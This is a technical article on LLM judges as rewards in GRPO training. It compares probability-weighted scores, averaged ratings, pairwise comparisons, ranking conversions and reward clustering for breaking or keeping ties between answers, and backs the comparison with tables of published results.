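Probability weighting lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy by ten points. When Girrbach and colleagues had the judges rank answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, Qwen3 14B's probability-weighted ranking had a correlation of −0.15 with GPT-5-mini's, compared with 0.40 for its written ratings. They attribute this to poorly calibrated output probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so a 10 takes two tokens. If the code read the "1" that begins a 10 as a rating of 1, the best answers would have received some of the lowest scores. A test on a 1–9 scale would show whether this is the reason.

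The same ranking test is their closest experiment to GRPO, because it measures the order of several answers to one prompt. The weighted scores did better than written 1–10 ratings for Llama (0.45 against 0.30), Selene (0.48 against 0.40) and Phi-4 (0.42 against 0.38). The "yes" probabilities did about the same as the written ratings, except for Selene (0.35) and for Prometheus, which failed again. However, the answers came from many different models, unlike those in a GRPO response group.

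The gains disappeared when Girrbach and colleagues measured how closely scores tracked reference ratings across many questions. Averaged over these benchmarks, weighted scores had a correlation of 0.60 for Llama and 0.64 for Selene, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for written ratings. As noted earlier, this kind of agreement doesn't depend much on resolution.

The probes are the hardest of the three to assess. They rescued Prometheus and Qwen3, but their results varied considerably between training runs. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs, the Qwen3 probe scored 0.90 and the same model's written ratings scored 0.61. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists results for many specialised judges on a smaller version of JudgeBench, and none is above 78.4%. The probe is a simple classifier on a 14-billion-parameter model, yet it beats them all by more than ten points, so its result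 needs independent replication. On another benchmark, UltraFeedback, the same probe scored 0.68 and written ratings scored 0.79.

### Averaging repeated ratings

If the judge reasons before scoring or its provider hides the probabilities, a developer can instead ask for several ratings of each answer and average them. The average of two whole-number ratings on a 1–10 scale can take 19 values, and the average of eight can take 73, so ties become rarer. Averaging also reduces random error, because the average of n independent ratings has 1/n the variance of a single rating.

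The example of answers A and B shows how quickly this works. The percentages follow from the judge's probabilities, with each rating drawn independently.

| Score used for each answer | A scores higher | Tie | B scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled rating | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Average of two | 60% | 26% | 13% |
| Average of eight | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| Probability-weighted score | 100% | 0% | 0% |

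The average of sampled ratings approaches the probability-weighted score as the number of samples grows, so Liu and colleagues could use 20 samples in place of GPT-4's hidden probabilities. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also uses 20 samples to estimate scores on a 0–4 scale. If a judge reasons before scoring, each sample should include its own reasoning, because drawing 20 scores after a single explanation would miss the variation between explanations.

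Song and colleagues directly measured how averaging affects ties. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a critique of an answer and then a score. The training data contained only pairs of one better and one worse answer, but the trained judge reads one answer at a time. They sampled several scores per answer at temperature 1, averaged them, and tested the judge on four benchmarks of answer pairs.

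| Scores averaged | Pairs tied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79.6% |
| 8 | 0.47% | 81.4% |

Whether the rise in accuracy shows better judgement depends on how the benchmarks count ties. If a tie counts as wrong, coin flips on the ties that disappeared would have added about 3 points with two scores and 3.9 with eight. The actual gains were 2.4 and 4.2, so they would be little evidence of better judgement. If a tie counts as half right, coin flips would add nothing, and the whole gain would reflect better judgement. Either way, ties fell sharply, as expected from the arithmetic.

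The tie rate was already low with one score, far below those of the off-the-shelf judges in Girrbach and colleagues' tests. The benchmarks differ, and training the judge to score better answers above worse ones probably also helped.

Dropping the reasoning to use token probabilities may not be worthwhile for this kind of judge. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version to give only a score, its average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 74.0% to 71.6%. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for small judges, but those judges had not been trained to reason about answers in a comparable way. Averaging lets a developer keep the reasoning and still get fine-grained scores, but it takes more compute.

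### What each method costs

Probability weighting takes the least compute of the remedies. For a group of eight answers, it needs eight short calls, in each of which the judge reads one answer and produces a single token. The "yes" method takes the same amount of compute. A probe also needs one pass per answer, but it requires training data and access to the judge's activations as well, so it can't be used with commercial judges whose providers don't share activations.

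For a group of eight answers, averaging eight ratings per answer takes 64 ratings, and averaging twenty takes 160. If the judge gives only a number, much of the computation goes into reading the prompt and the answer, which the software can do once for all of that answer's ratings. If the judge reasons first, most of the computation goes into writing the reasoning, which grows in proportion to the number of ratings.

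Averaging several ratings per answer can take as many judge calls as comparing answers with one another. Song and colleagues describe a pairwise judge, RRM, that makes 32 comparisons for a group of eight answers, the same number of calls as rating each answer four times. With one rating per answer, their own judge took 210 seconds per training step, against 560 for another pairwise judge. Training their judge took 22 extra hours but saved 61 hours in the run that used it.

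### Whether order survives bad calibration

The main objection to these methods is that a judge's probabilities are often poorly calibrated. A judge is *well calibrated* if the ratings to which it gives a 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. A judge that gives 99% to ratings it would change on a second reading is overconfident.

GRPO needs better answers to get higher scores, with reasonable gaps between them, but it doesn't need the probabilities to be accurate. For the "yes" method, simple overconfidence can't change the order of the scores. Sharpening the probabilities, as a lower temperature does, pushes those above one half towards 1 and those below it towards 0, but an answer with a higher probability of "yes" still scores higher.

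The gaps between scores are a bigger problem. Girrbach and colleagues found that most "yes" probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and their average correlation with reference ratings was only about 0.5 for Llama, Selene and Phi-4, compared with about 0.6 for weighted scores. They point out that a developer can rescale such scores freely without changing their order. Multiplying every score by the same number or adding a constant doesn't help in GRPO, which cancels both, but a curved rescaling changes the relative gaps. One example is the *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which turns "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 into about 0.4, 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2.

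| Probability of "yes" | GRPO advantage | Log odds | GRPO advantage from log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.73 | 0.4 | −1.50 |
| 0.99 | +0.54 | 4.6 | −0.21 |
| 0.999 | +0.59 | 6.9 | +0.50 |
| 0.9999 | +0.60 | 9.2 | +1.21 |

The top three answers are nearly tied on raw probabilities. Log odds separate them but also magnify noise in the last decimal places, so they help only if the judge's ranking at the extremes is reliable.

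Probability-weighted scores are more fragile, because overconfidence changes the probabilities before the code averages them. Suppose one answer gets a 6 with probability 0.4 and a 9 with probability 0.6, for a score of 7.8, and another is certain to get an 8. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The first answer then scores about 8.1 and overtakes the second. Answers A and B keep their order under the same change, scoring about 8.17 and 7.83. The order is most likely to change when a judge's probabilities have two separate peaks.

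In practice, the "yes" probabilities bunched at the extremes but still ordered answers fairly well. For the four judges that could use them, they put 74–78% of pairs in the right order, about as many as written ratings with ties broken at random. The spread of a judge's probabilities also reflects some real uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings without reasoning were more spread out on pairs where people disagreed about which answer was better, though the correlation was weak (0.24) and weaker for Llama (0.14).

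A wide spread of scores across answers doesn't indicate that a model ranks them well, either. Selene's and Llama's weighted scores varied little, while Phi-4's and the Qwen models' varied much more. Yet Selene and Llama came closest to GPT-5-mini's order in the ranking test.

Fixing the calibration wouldn't remove a consistent bias. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's weighted scores were higher on average for GPT-3.5's summaries than for human-written ones, even among pairs where human judges preferred the human-written summary. The differences were less than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so whole-number ratings would often hide them. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained on such scores could learn the judge's biases instead of the task. To test whether weighting helps, developers can collect pairs of answers to which their judge gave the same written rating, have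 people pick the better answer in each pair, and check whether the weighted scores agree with those choices clearly more than half the time.

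## Comparing answers directly to break ties

A judge can compare answers to the same prompt directly, whereas a longer scale, a probability-weighted score and an average of repeated ratings all have it grade one answer at a time. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one, and an answer's reward is usually its *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a *group ranking*, the judge reads the whole response group in one prompt and puts the answers in order. *Tie-breaking proper* keeps the ratings and compares only answers with equal ratings, so the comparison can't overturn a difference in the ratings.

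Random tie-breaking chooses between tied answers by chance. Best-of-N needs it when top scores tie, because the user can receive only one answer. In GRPO it does harm, because it arbitrarily gives unequal advantages to answers that would otherwise get equal ones. A direct comparison is worth the extra compute only if it picks the better of two tied answers clearly more often than chance.

### Pairs that the ratings had tied

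GPT-5 can often tell two answers apart after giving them the same rating. For 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg compared the preferences implied by GPT-5's separate 0–100 ratings with its replies to a prompt that showed both answers and allowed "A", "B" or "tie".

| Method | Pairs tied | Right when not tied | Right, counting ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
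| Pairwise comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

These are best-of-2 results, and 500 of the pairs include a deliberately bad answer that is easy to spot. The 21.1% here is therefore close to the 21.0% in the best-of-4 benchmark only by coincidence, and the useful comparison is between the two rows.

GPT-5 could often identify the better answer in a direct comparison even when it had rated both answers the same. Its ratings tied 3,662 pairs whose reference labels differed. The direct comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the labels were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

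The comparisons also did better on pairs that the ratings had separated. The published totals imply that they were right on about 82–85% of those pairs, against 75.2% for the ratings. Using comparisons only to break ties would therefore leave the ratings' mistakes on those pairs uncorrected.

### Choosing the best of four

The advantage is less certain with four candidates. Landesberg tested three ways of scoring on the 3,741 benchmark prompts that had any pairwise data: the raw ratings, the same ratings converted to 20 levels, and the number of available comparisons each answer won.

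| Scoring | Pairs tied | Best answer picked | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 65.1% | 31.8% | 20.7% |
| Ratings on 20 levels | 65.2% | 31.8% | 20.7% |
| Wins in comparisons | 41.2% | 40.8% | 51.3% |

GPT-5's raw ratings already used only about 20 values, so restricting them to 20 levels changed almost nothing. Landesberg takes the match between the first two rows as a sign that coarse scores aren't the whole problem, but the test can't show what a judge with finer scores would do.

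The third row is based on incomplete data. Four answers make six pairs, but the 7,000 comparisons average fewer than two per prompt, and only 0.02% of prompts had all six pairs compared. Many of the remaining ties probably come from missing comparisons, so Landesberg treats the result as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

When Landesberg ran all six comparisons for every prompt, they did worse than four separate ratings.

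| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, four ratings | Recovery, six comparisons | Tokens, comparisons against ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times as many |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times as many |

Both samples are small. GPT-5's ratings recovered 79.8% here and 21.0% in the main benchmark, so the two tests can't be measuring quite the same thing. Both judges did slightly better with four comparisons than with all six (14.5% and 73.2%), which suggests a lot of noise. Still, the result rules out the claim that comparison always improves selection. Landesberg concludes that the gain depends on the model and the setting.

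### Ratings that pile up at 0 and 9

A larger test, reported in Yu's *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), favours comparison. Yu fixed the analysis before collecting the data. Two Gemini judges assessed 2,046 text descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings, in 279 groups of about seven. They rated each description from 0 to 10, ranked each group with ties allowed, and compared a sample of pairs directly. Yu checked their judgements against the simulator's reward for what happened next. In the table, a tie counts as half right.

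| Judge | Separate ratings | Group ranking | Pairwise comparison | Pairs tied by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger judge, ranked descriptions more accurately than Flash-Lite but rated them less accurately. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, together almost half of the total, so its ratings tied half of the pairs. Its rankings tied only 2.7%. Ties explain only part of the accuracy gap between its ratings and rankings, because on the pairs each method separated, the ratings were right about 61% of the time and the rankings about 66%.

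The judges' 66% accuracy is modest, partly because of the simulator's ranking they were compared against. When one lander crashed and the other didn't, both judges ranked them correctly every time. They often disagreed with the simulator about landers that came to rest and landers that ran out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. The stated goal was to come to rest on the pad and didn't mention the engines. The test also used factual descriptions of physical events, and essays or medical advice may be harder to rank.

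### Turning a ranking into a reward

GRPO needs a number for each answer, so the code has to convert the order into scores. Suppose the judge puts answer A first, B and C level in the next tier, and D last. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, give an answer one point for each answer below it and half a point for each answer level with it, then divide by the number of other answers:

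score = (answers below + ½ × answers level) / (K − 1)

K is the number of ranked answers. A has three answers below it and scores 3/3 = 1. B and C each have one answer below and one tied with it, and score 1.5/3 = 0.5. D scores 0. Six pairwise comparisons that matched the ranking would give the same win rates, but the ranking takes only one call. The code then *centres* the scores by subtracting their mean of 0.5, which leaves +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5.

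Centred and uncentred scores give the same GRPO advantages when used alone. Centring matters to Jia and colleagues because they add the ranking to another reward. A program first gives each answer 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise, and the judge then ranks only the correct answers. The ranking therefore breaks ties in the strict sense, because the program gave all the correct answers the same reward. Correct answers receive total rewards between 0.5 and 1.5, and incorrect answers keep 0.

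Other conversions change how the reward falls from first place to last. With four answers and no ties, win rates are evenly spaced at 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Inverse-rank scoring rescales 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 to run from 0 to 1, giving 1, 0.33, 0.11 and 0. Compared with win rates, this raises the best answer's advantage from +1.34 to +1.65 and lowers the second-best answer's from +0.45 to −0.07. Jia and colleagues trained models with win rates, inverse ranks and two other conversions, and their main accuracy measure varied only between 53.2% and 54.7%, so the choice seems to matter little once the order is good.

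Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use the evenly spaced conversion when there is no automatic check. When there is one, they add a small bonus to the 0 or 1 from the check:

bonus = 0.1 × tanh(lowest rank / own rank − 1)

Tanh never exceeds 1, so the bonus can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. The bonus is meant to favour the top answers strongly, but in a group of eight, first place gets 0.1000 and second place gets 0.0995, so the top two are nearly tied again. The gaps are larger in the middle of the order, where fourth place gets 0.076 and fifth gets 0.054.

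The earlier example, in which a whole-number judge rated six of eight answers 8, shows how much a correct order can restore. Full ranking orders all eight answers, while tie-breaking orders only the six rated 8. The code here spreads those six evenly between 7.5 and 8.5 so that they stay between the 7 and the 9. The table gives the advantages of the four better answers, and the other four have the same values with a minus sign.

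| True quality | From true quality | From ratings | Ratings with ties broken | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | +1.52 | +2.00 | +1.79 | +1.53 |
| 8.4 | +1.02 | 0 | +0.75 | +1.09 |
| 8.3 | +0.76 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.65 |
| 8.1 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.22 |

If the judge orders the answers correctly, both methods come much closer to the true advantages than the ratings do. Full ranking comes closest because these answers happen to be spread fairly evenly.

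### Training on comparisons

Four teams have trained models on comparisons and reported better results than with separate scores, but most of them also changed things other than the scoring format.

The cleanest of these experiments is probably the one by Jia and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model on reasoning questions about images. In one run, a 20-billion-parameter judge rated each answer's reasoning from 0 to 1, and in another the same judge ranked the correct answers. The share of test questions with a correct final answer and reasoning that supported it was 47.4% when training rewarded only correctness, 52.3% with ratings added and 54.7% with rankings added. The test had 2,500 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about two points, and the lead of rankings over ratings is suggestive but not large.

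Jia and colleagues also repeated both kinds of judging four times on the same answers. The rewards from rankings varied less between repeats, with an average variance of 0.016, compared with 0.026 for ratings. Part of this difference arises because the ranking reward is always zero for a wrong answer, while ratings can vary on every answer.

Wang and colleagues, who blame the "illusory advantage" for damaged pictures, use win rates as rewards in their image-generation method, *Pref-GRPO*. For each prompt, they generate eight images, have a preference model compare every pair, and pass the win rates to the usual GRPO formula. On their test of how faithfully images follow a prompt, the generator scored 61.3 before this training, the best model trained on scores given to each image separately reached 63.6, and the one trained on win rates reached 69.5. The largest gains were in rendering text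 (34.4 to 47.1) and logical relationships (32.1 to 44.1), and image quality also rose.

Wang and colleagues credit some of the gain to win rates spreading across the whole range from 0 to 1 while scores cluster. The wider spread can't be the reason, because GRPO normalizes it away, but win rates can change the order of the images and the relative gaps between them. The model that made the comparisons was also different from the models that gave the scores, so it may have been a better judge.

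In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had judges assess all the candidate translations of a sentence together. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 70.1% of pairs in the right order this way, against 56.2% with separate scores. The measure counts a tie as an error unless the reference also has one, so breaking ties at random would also gain some of the 14 points. On a set of idioms and slang, separate scores from DeepSeek-R1 got 47.2% of pairs right. That could come from guessing, or equally from a judge that ties many pairs and often orders the others correctly.

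Yang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write an analysis of the group, a ranking, and scores that follow the ranking, and used it as the reward for a translation model. The translations improved by 15.9 points on a language model's grading scale across seven target languages. This gain is relative to the translator before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't separate the effect of joint judging from that of training in general. A reward model of the same size that scored each translation alone provides a more direct comparison. It failed to penalise the translator for answering in English when asked for other languages, so the translator learned to do this, whereas the group model did penalise it.

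Of these experiments, only the one by Niu and colleagues isolates the effect of converting scores to ranks. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on writing tasks with scores from two existing reward models, then repeated the training with the same scores turned into ranks. Results on a writing benchmark rose from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. These reward models give finely graded scores that seldom tie, so the gain of about a point comes from evening out the gaps between scores, not from breaking ties. Training with a reward model that they had trained to rank answers directly gave a much higher result, 81.3, but that reward model also had different training data, and the benchmark's own model did the grading.

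Yu's experiment had less favourable results. A judge ranked simulated landings during training, with an added instruction to land on the left half of the pad, which the simulator's own reward ignored. The policy learned the instruction in all five runs, and 99% of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left. But only 27% of flights landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. Nearly every flight crashed early in training, and the judge ranked only 53% of pairs of similar crashes correctly. In an earlier version, the descriptions left out speed and leg contact, and every flight crashed. The judge had picked the left landing 98% of the time in a test before training, but that test used good landings, which the policy didn't yet produce.

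### The cost in judge calls

Comparing every pair among G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 calls, so eight answers need 28 comparisons but only 8 ratings, and sixteen need 120 comparisons but only 16 ratings. Each comparison also includes two answers, so with eight answers the model reads seven times as many answers when comparing as when rating.

Comparing only the tied pairs saves few calls when ties are common. If 66% of pairs tie, as with GPT-5, eight ratings and about 18 comparisons add up to 26 calls, hardly fewer than the 28 needed to compare every pair. At a tie rate of 36%, the average of the twelve judges on a 1–10 scale, the total is about 18. Ranking each tied set in one call takes even fewer, and the group with six 8s would need only one extra call.

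A judge can rank a whole group in one call, reading each answer once. Yang and colleagues found this 1.5 times as fast as using a comparable model that scores translations separately. The drawback is a longer input, since it must contain every answer. Yang and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall for groups larger than the two to four candidates the judge saw in training. Niu and colleagues' ranking model takes four answers at a time, so they split a group of eight in half. An answer's rank then depends partly on which half it is in.

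### Order and style biases

A judge that compares answers may favour whichever it reads first. Asking about each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict flips removes most of this bias but doubles the number of calls to the judge. Yu proves that randomizing the order is enough to keep the training direction right on average, because the bias then favours each answer equally often and only adds noise.

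Yu tested this with artificial errors in about a quarter of the comparisons. The landing policy earned an average return of 262 without errors, 250 when the errors favoured one position, and 258 when they fell mainly on near-equal pairs. The return dropped to 70 when the errors fell at random on all pairs, including the clear ones. A judge that is unsure about close calls may therefore be good enough, but one that sometimes misses obvious differences is not.

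Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't help with a preference for length or confident wording, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Landesberg cites work by Jeong and colleagues in which comparison amplified judges' biases. One plausible reason is that a preference for long answers worth a tenth of a point often disappears when a judge rounds its ratings, but can decide every close pair in a direct comparison. Niu and colleagues counter this on tasks with an automatic check. They sort correct answers into length bands, shorter first, and use the model's preference only within a band. Removing this rule left average accuracy about the same (47.2% against 47.1%) and made answers about 5% longer.

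### Gaps, equal answers and the rest of the group

A ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose four answers are worth 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 2. Exact scores give the third answer an advantage of +0.54 because it is nearly as good as the best. A ranking gives it −0.45, so training discourages a good answer. In Yu's more extreme example, one option always has a reward of 0, while another has a reward of 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second option averages −1.1 but wins 90% of comparisons, so training on win rates favors it. Standard GRPO also favored it in all 20 of Yu's test runs with numerical rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation also shrinks rare large losses. A judge can preserve the gaps between answers by reading them together and still scoring each one, as the translation model does.

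Direct comparison can also separate answers that are equally good. In Landesberg's audit, the ratings and the reference labels both tied on about 525 pairs. The totals imply that the comparison picked a winner in at least 320 of them, although the prompt allowed a tie. GRPO gives such choices as much weight as rankings based on real differences. If all eight answers are equally good and the judge ranks them without ties, the top answer gets an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, whereas eight equal ratings would have left the policy unchanged. Allowing ties in the ranking helps only if the judge uses them.

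A ranking reward still depends on which other answers the policy happened to sample, so the same answer can earn 1 in a weak group and 0 in a strong one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model rewards the best translation in a group even when all are poor.

This is a smaller change for GRPO than it seems, because GRPO already computes advantages relative to the group. Yu also proves that an answer's average reward over many groups is its win rate against the current policy, so the random sampling of the other answers adds noise but no bias.

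Group dependence causes more problems outside plain GRPO. Win rates average 0.5 in every group, however good the answers are, so a critic or a running average of past rewards can't learn from them which prompts are harder. Developers also can't tell from the average reward whether the policy is improving.

Adding a ranking to a check for correctness can penalize correct answers. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and the judge ranks them without ties. Under Jia and colleagues' method, the six earn between 0.5 and 1.5 and the group mean is 0.75, so the two lowest-ranked correct answers get negative advantages. With correctness alone, all six would have been reinforced. Niu and colleagues limit this penalty by never letting a correct answer's advantage fall below −0.001, so a low-ranked correct answer has almost no effect on training.

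## When equal answers should tie

Longer scales, probability-weighted scores and direct comparisons all separate answers that a judge would otherwise tie. This helps only if one of the answers is better. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call giving different scores to equally good answers *oversensitivity*, and argue that it can teach a policy undesirable behavior. They tested learned reward models, which give continuous scores, rather than prompted judges.

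Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Wimbledon awards separate titles for singles and doubles, so there were several champions, and any one of them is a complete answer. The table gives the scores of ArmoRM, a learned reward model, for six champions and two players who didn't win that year. The last two columns show the GRPO advantages if the eight names formed a response group, calculated first from ArmoRM's scores and then from a reward of 1 for a champion and 0 for anyone else.

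| Answer | Correct? | ArmoRM score | Advantage from ArmoRM | Advantage from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | 0.084 | +1.90 | +0.58 |
| Simona Halep | yes | 0.074 | +1.39 | +0.58 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | 0.048 | +0.05 | +0.58 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | 0.042 | −0.26 | +0.58 |
| Jack Sock | no | 0.035 | −0.63 | −1.73 |
| Robert Farah | yes | 0.032 | −0.78 | +0.58 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | 0.031 | −0.83 | +0.58 |
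| Martina Hingis | no | 0.031 | −0.83 | −1.73 |

Training on ArmoRM's scores would push the policy hardest towards Djokovic. It would also discourage the men's doubles champions, Cabal and Farah, more than Sock, a wrong answer. Another reward model, Skywork V1, gave Djokovic −1.3 and also scored Farah just below Sock, at −19.3 against −18.8.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

*Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two unequal answers gets the higher score. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score, so it is 100% minus the oversensitivity. Continuous scores almost never match exactly, so Viswanathan and colleagues count any gap smaller than a set tolerance as a tie.

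The eight names form 12 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and 16 pairs of equal answers (15 pairs of champions and one pair of wrong names). At a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM puts 7 of the 12 unequal pairs in the right order, a discriminative ability of 58%. It ties 3 of the 16 equal pairs, a specificity of 19%.

Ordinary pairwise accuracy mixes the two measures:

accuracy = q × specificity + (1 − q) × discriminative ability

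As in the earlier formula for the tie rate, q is the share of pairs in which the answers are equally good. If q is 30%, a scorer that orders every unequal pair correctly but never ties has an accuracy of 70%. A scorer that is right on 70% of unequal pairs and 70% of equal pairs has the same accuracy. The first scorer's only mistake is scoring equally good answers differently, while the second also makes mistakes on answers that differ in quality.

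Most benchmarks contain no equal pairs. When q is zero, accuracy is the same as discriminative ability, so a model can get a perfect score even if it gives different scores to every pair of equally good answers. The best reward models reach 94% on RewardBench, one of these benchmarks, but that figure doesn't measure their specificity.

### How a perfect ranking can teach the wrong lesson

The argument against continuous rewards has three premises:

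1. The quality of answers to a prompt falls into a finite number of levels, because people can notice only so many differences.
2. A reward reflects the quality level plus an error, and the error is always less than half the gap between levels.
3. The error depends on features of the answer that are easier to learn than quality.

If all three hold, a policy trained on the continuous reward will learn the errors as well as the quality. Viswanathan and colleagues call the error noise, but it isn't random for a given answer. A reward model that scores singles champions higher will do so every time, so the error doesn't cancel out over many groups.

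Suppose bad answers score 6 on average and good ones 8, with errors of up to a point either way. Bad answers then score between 5 and 7, and good ones between 7 and 9. Every good answer outscores every bad one, but two equally good answers might score 7.2 and 8.9, and they will almost never tie.

Ignoring small gaps only partly solves this. If errors are spread evenly over their range and ε is the tolerance as a share of the gap between levels, then for answers one level apart:

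- discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2
- specificity = ε(2 − ε)

| Rule | Unequal pairs in the right order | Equal pairs tied | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tolerance | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tolerance of a quarter of the gap | 96.9% | 43.8% | 70.3% |
| Tolerance of half the gap | 87.5% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Tolerance of two-thirds of the gap | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Threshold halfway between the levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

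No tolerance can raise the average above 83.3%, but a well-placed threshold makes both measures perfect. In the example, the code would give a reward of 1 to scores above 7 and 0 to the rest. The scores 7.2 and 8.9 then tie despite being 1.7 points apart, while 6.9 and 7.2 stay separate. The threshold works because it depends on where the scores lie, whereas a tolerance uses only the distance between them.

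This result assumes that errors never reach half the gap. Normally distributed errors have no such limit, so some good answers score below the threshold and some bad ones score above it. The next table applies the paper's formulas for this case, again with a threshold halfway between two levels. The first column is the gap between the levels divided by the standard deviation of the errors.

| Gap ÷ error | Right order, raw scores | Right order, threshold | Unequal pairs tied, threshold | Wrong order, threshold | Equal pairs tied, threshold |
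|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 47.8% | 42.7% | 9.5% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 70.8% | 26.7% | 2.5% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 95.6% |

Raw scores tie none of the equal pairs at zero tolerance. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the threshold always gives a higher average of discriminative ability and specificity, but this average weights the two equally. When the gap is twice the error, the threshold ties 26.7% of unequal pairs, about four-fifths of which the raw scores had ordered correctly. A developer whose policy seldom produces equally good answers would lose more than they gained by using the threshold.

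### Clustering scores that are close together

A developer doesn't know where the levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each response group. Their method, *reward clustering*, needs no new training:

1. The reward model scores each answer four times with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal values (here 2%), so that the scores vary slightly.
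2. The code calculates the standard deviation of each answer's scores as a measure of its uncertainty.
3. For each pair of answers, it estimates the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount, Δ.
4. It groups the answers into clusters in which every pair has a probability above a cut-off, such as 80%.
5. It ranks the clusters by average score and uses the rank as the reward, so all answers in a cluster tie.

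The probability in step 3 comes from treating both scores as normally distributed:

P = Φ((Δ − gap) / τ) − Φ((−Δ − gap) / τ)

The gap is the difference between the two scores, and τ is the square root of the sum of their variances. The extra scoring makes GRPO training take about 15% longer.

Whether two answers tie under this formula depends mostly on Δ. If the gap between their scores is larger than Δ, the probability can't exceed 50%, however uncertain the scores are. The cut-off was 60% or 80% in all the experiments, so such a pair never tied. If the gap is smaller than Δ, more uncertainty makes a tie less likely. With Δ at 10 and a cut-off of 80%, scores of −1.3 and −8.2 tie if each has a standard deviation of 1.5 (P = 93%), but not if each has a standard deviation of 4 (P = 71%).

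This may explain why the number of dropout runs made almost no difference. Specificity for Skywork V1 was between 43.3% and 43.6% with 3, 4, 8 or 12 runs, compared with 42.4% without clustering, so the version tested hardly clustered. That makes the test weak evidence about the effect of the number of runs.

Viswanathan and colleagues used 13 handwritten prompts to choose Δ, which was 0.08 for ArmoRM. The eight Wimbledon scores span only 0.053, so all eight names fall into one cluster unless the dropout runs have a standard deviation above about 0.023, which is more than the standard deviation of the eight scores. If the names do fall into one cluster, the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. That is better than learning to favour Djokovic, but the wrong names would tie with the right ones.

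*Discretizing Reward Models* turns differences into ties, but other methods use uncertainty to lower an answer's reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward that, for normally distributed scores, equals the mean minus variance/(2β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If β is 1, two answers with the same mean score of 8 but standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 get rewards of about 7.9 and 7.5. This protects against overrated answers, but it can give equally good answers different rewards.

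### Results on RewardBench 2's Ties prompts

One benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), does include equal answers. Its Ties section has 102 prompts, written with help from AI models. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. A model's score on this section is 60% accuracy and 40% margin. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which every correct answer scores above every wrong one. Margin is the share on which the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one exceeds the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

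Viswanathan and colleagues measured specificity and discriminative ability on these prompts, counting gaps of less than a tenth of the normalized spread as ties. Each cell gives the result with raw scores, then with clustering.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | Benchmark's own Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% | 80.2% → 69.8% |
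| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% | 71.4% → 56.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% | 67.7% → 45.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% | 49.4% → 43.7% |

With raw scores, all four models separated more than half of the equal pairs. Clustering raised specificity for all of them, but the gains were small except for GRM, which also lost 14 points of discriminative ability.

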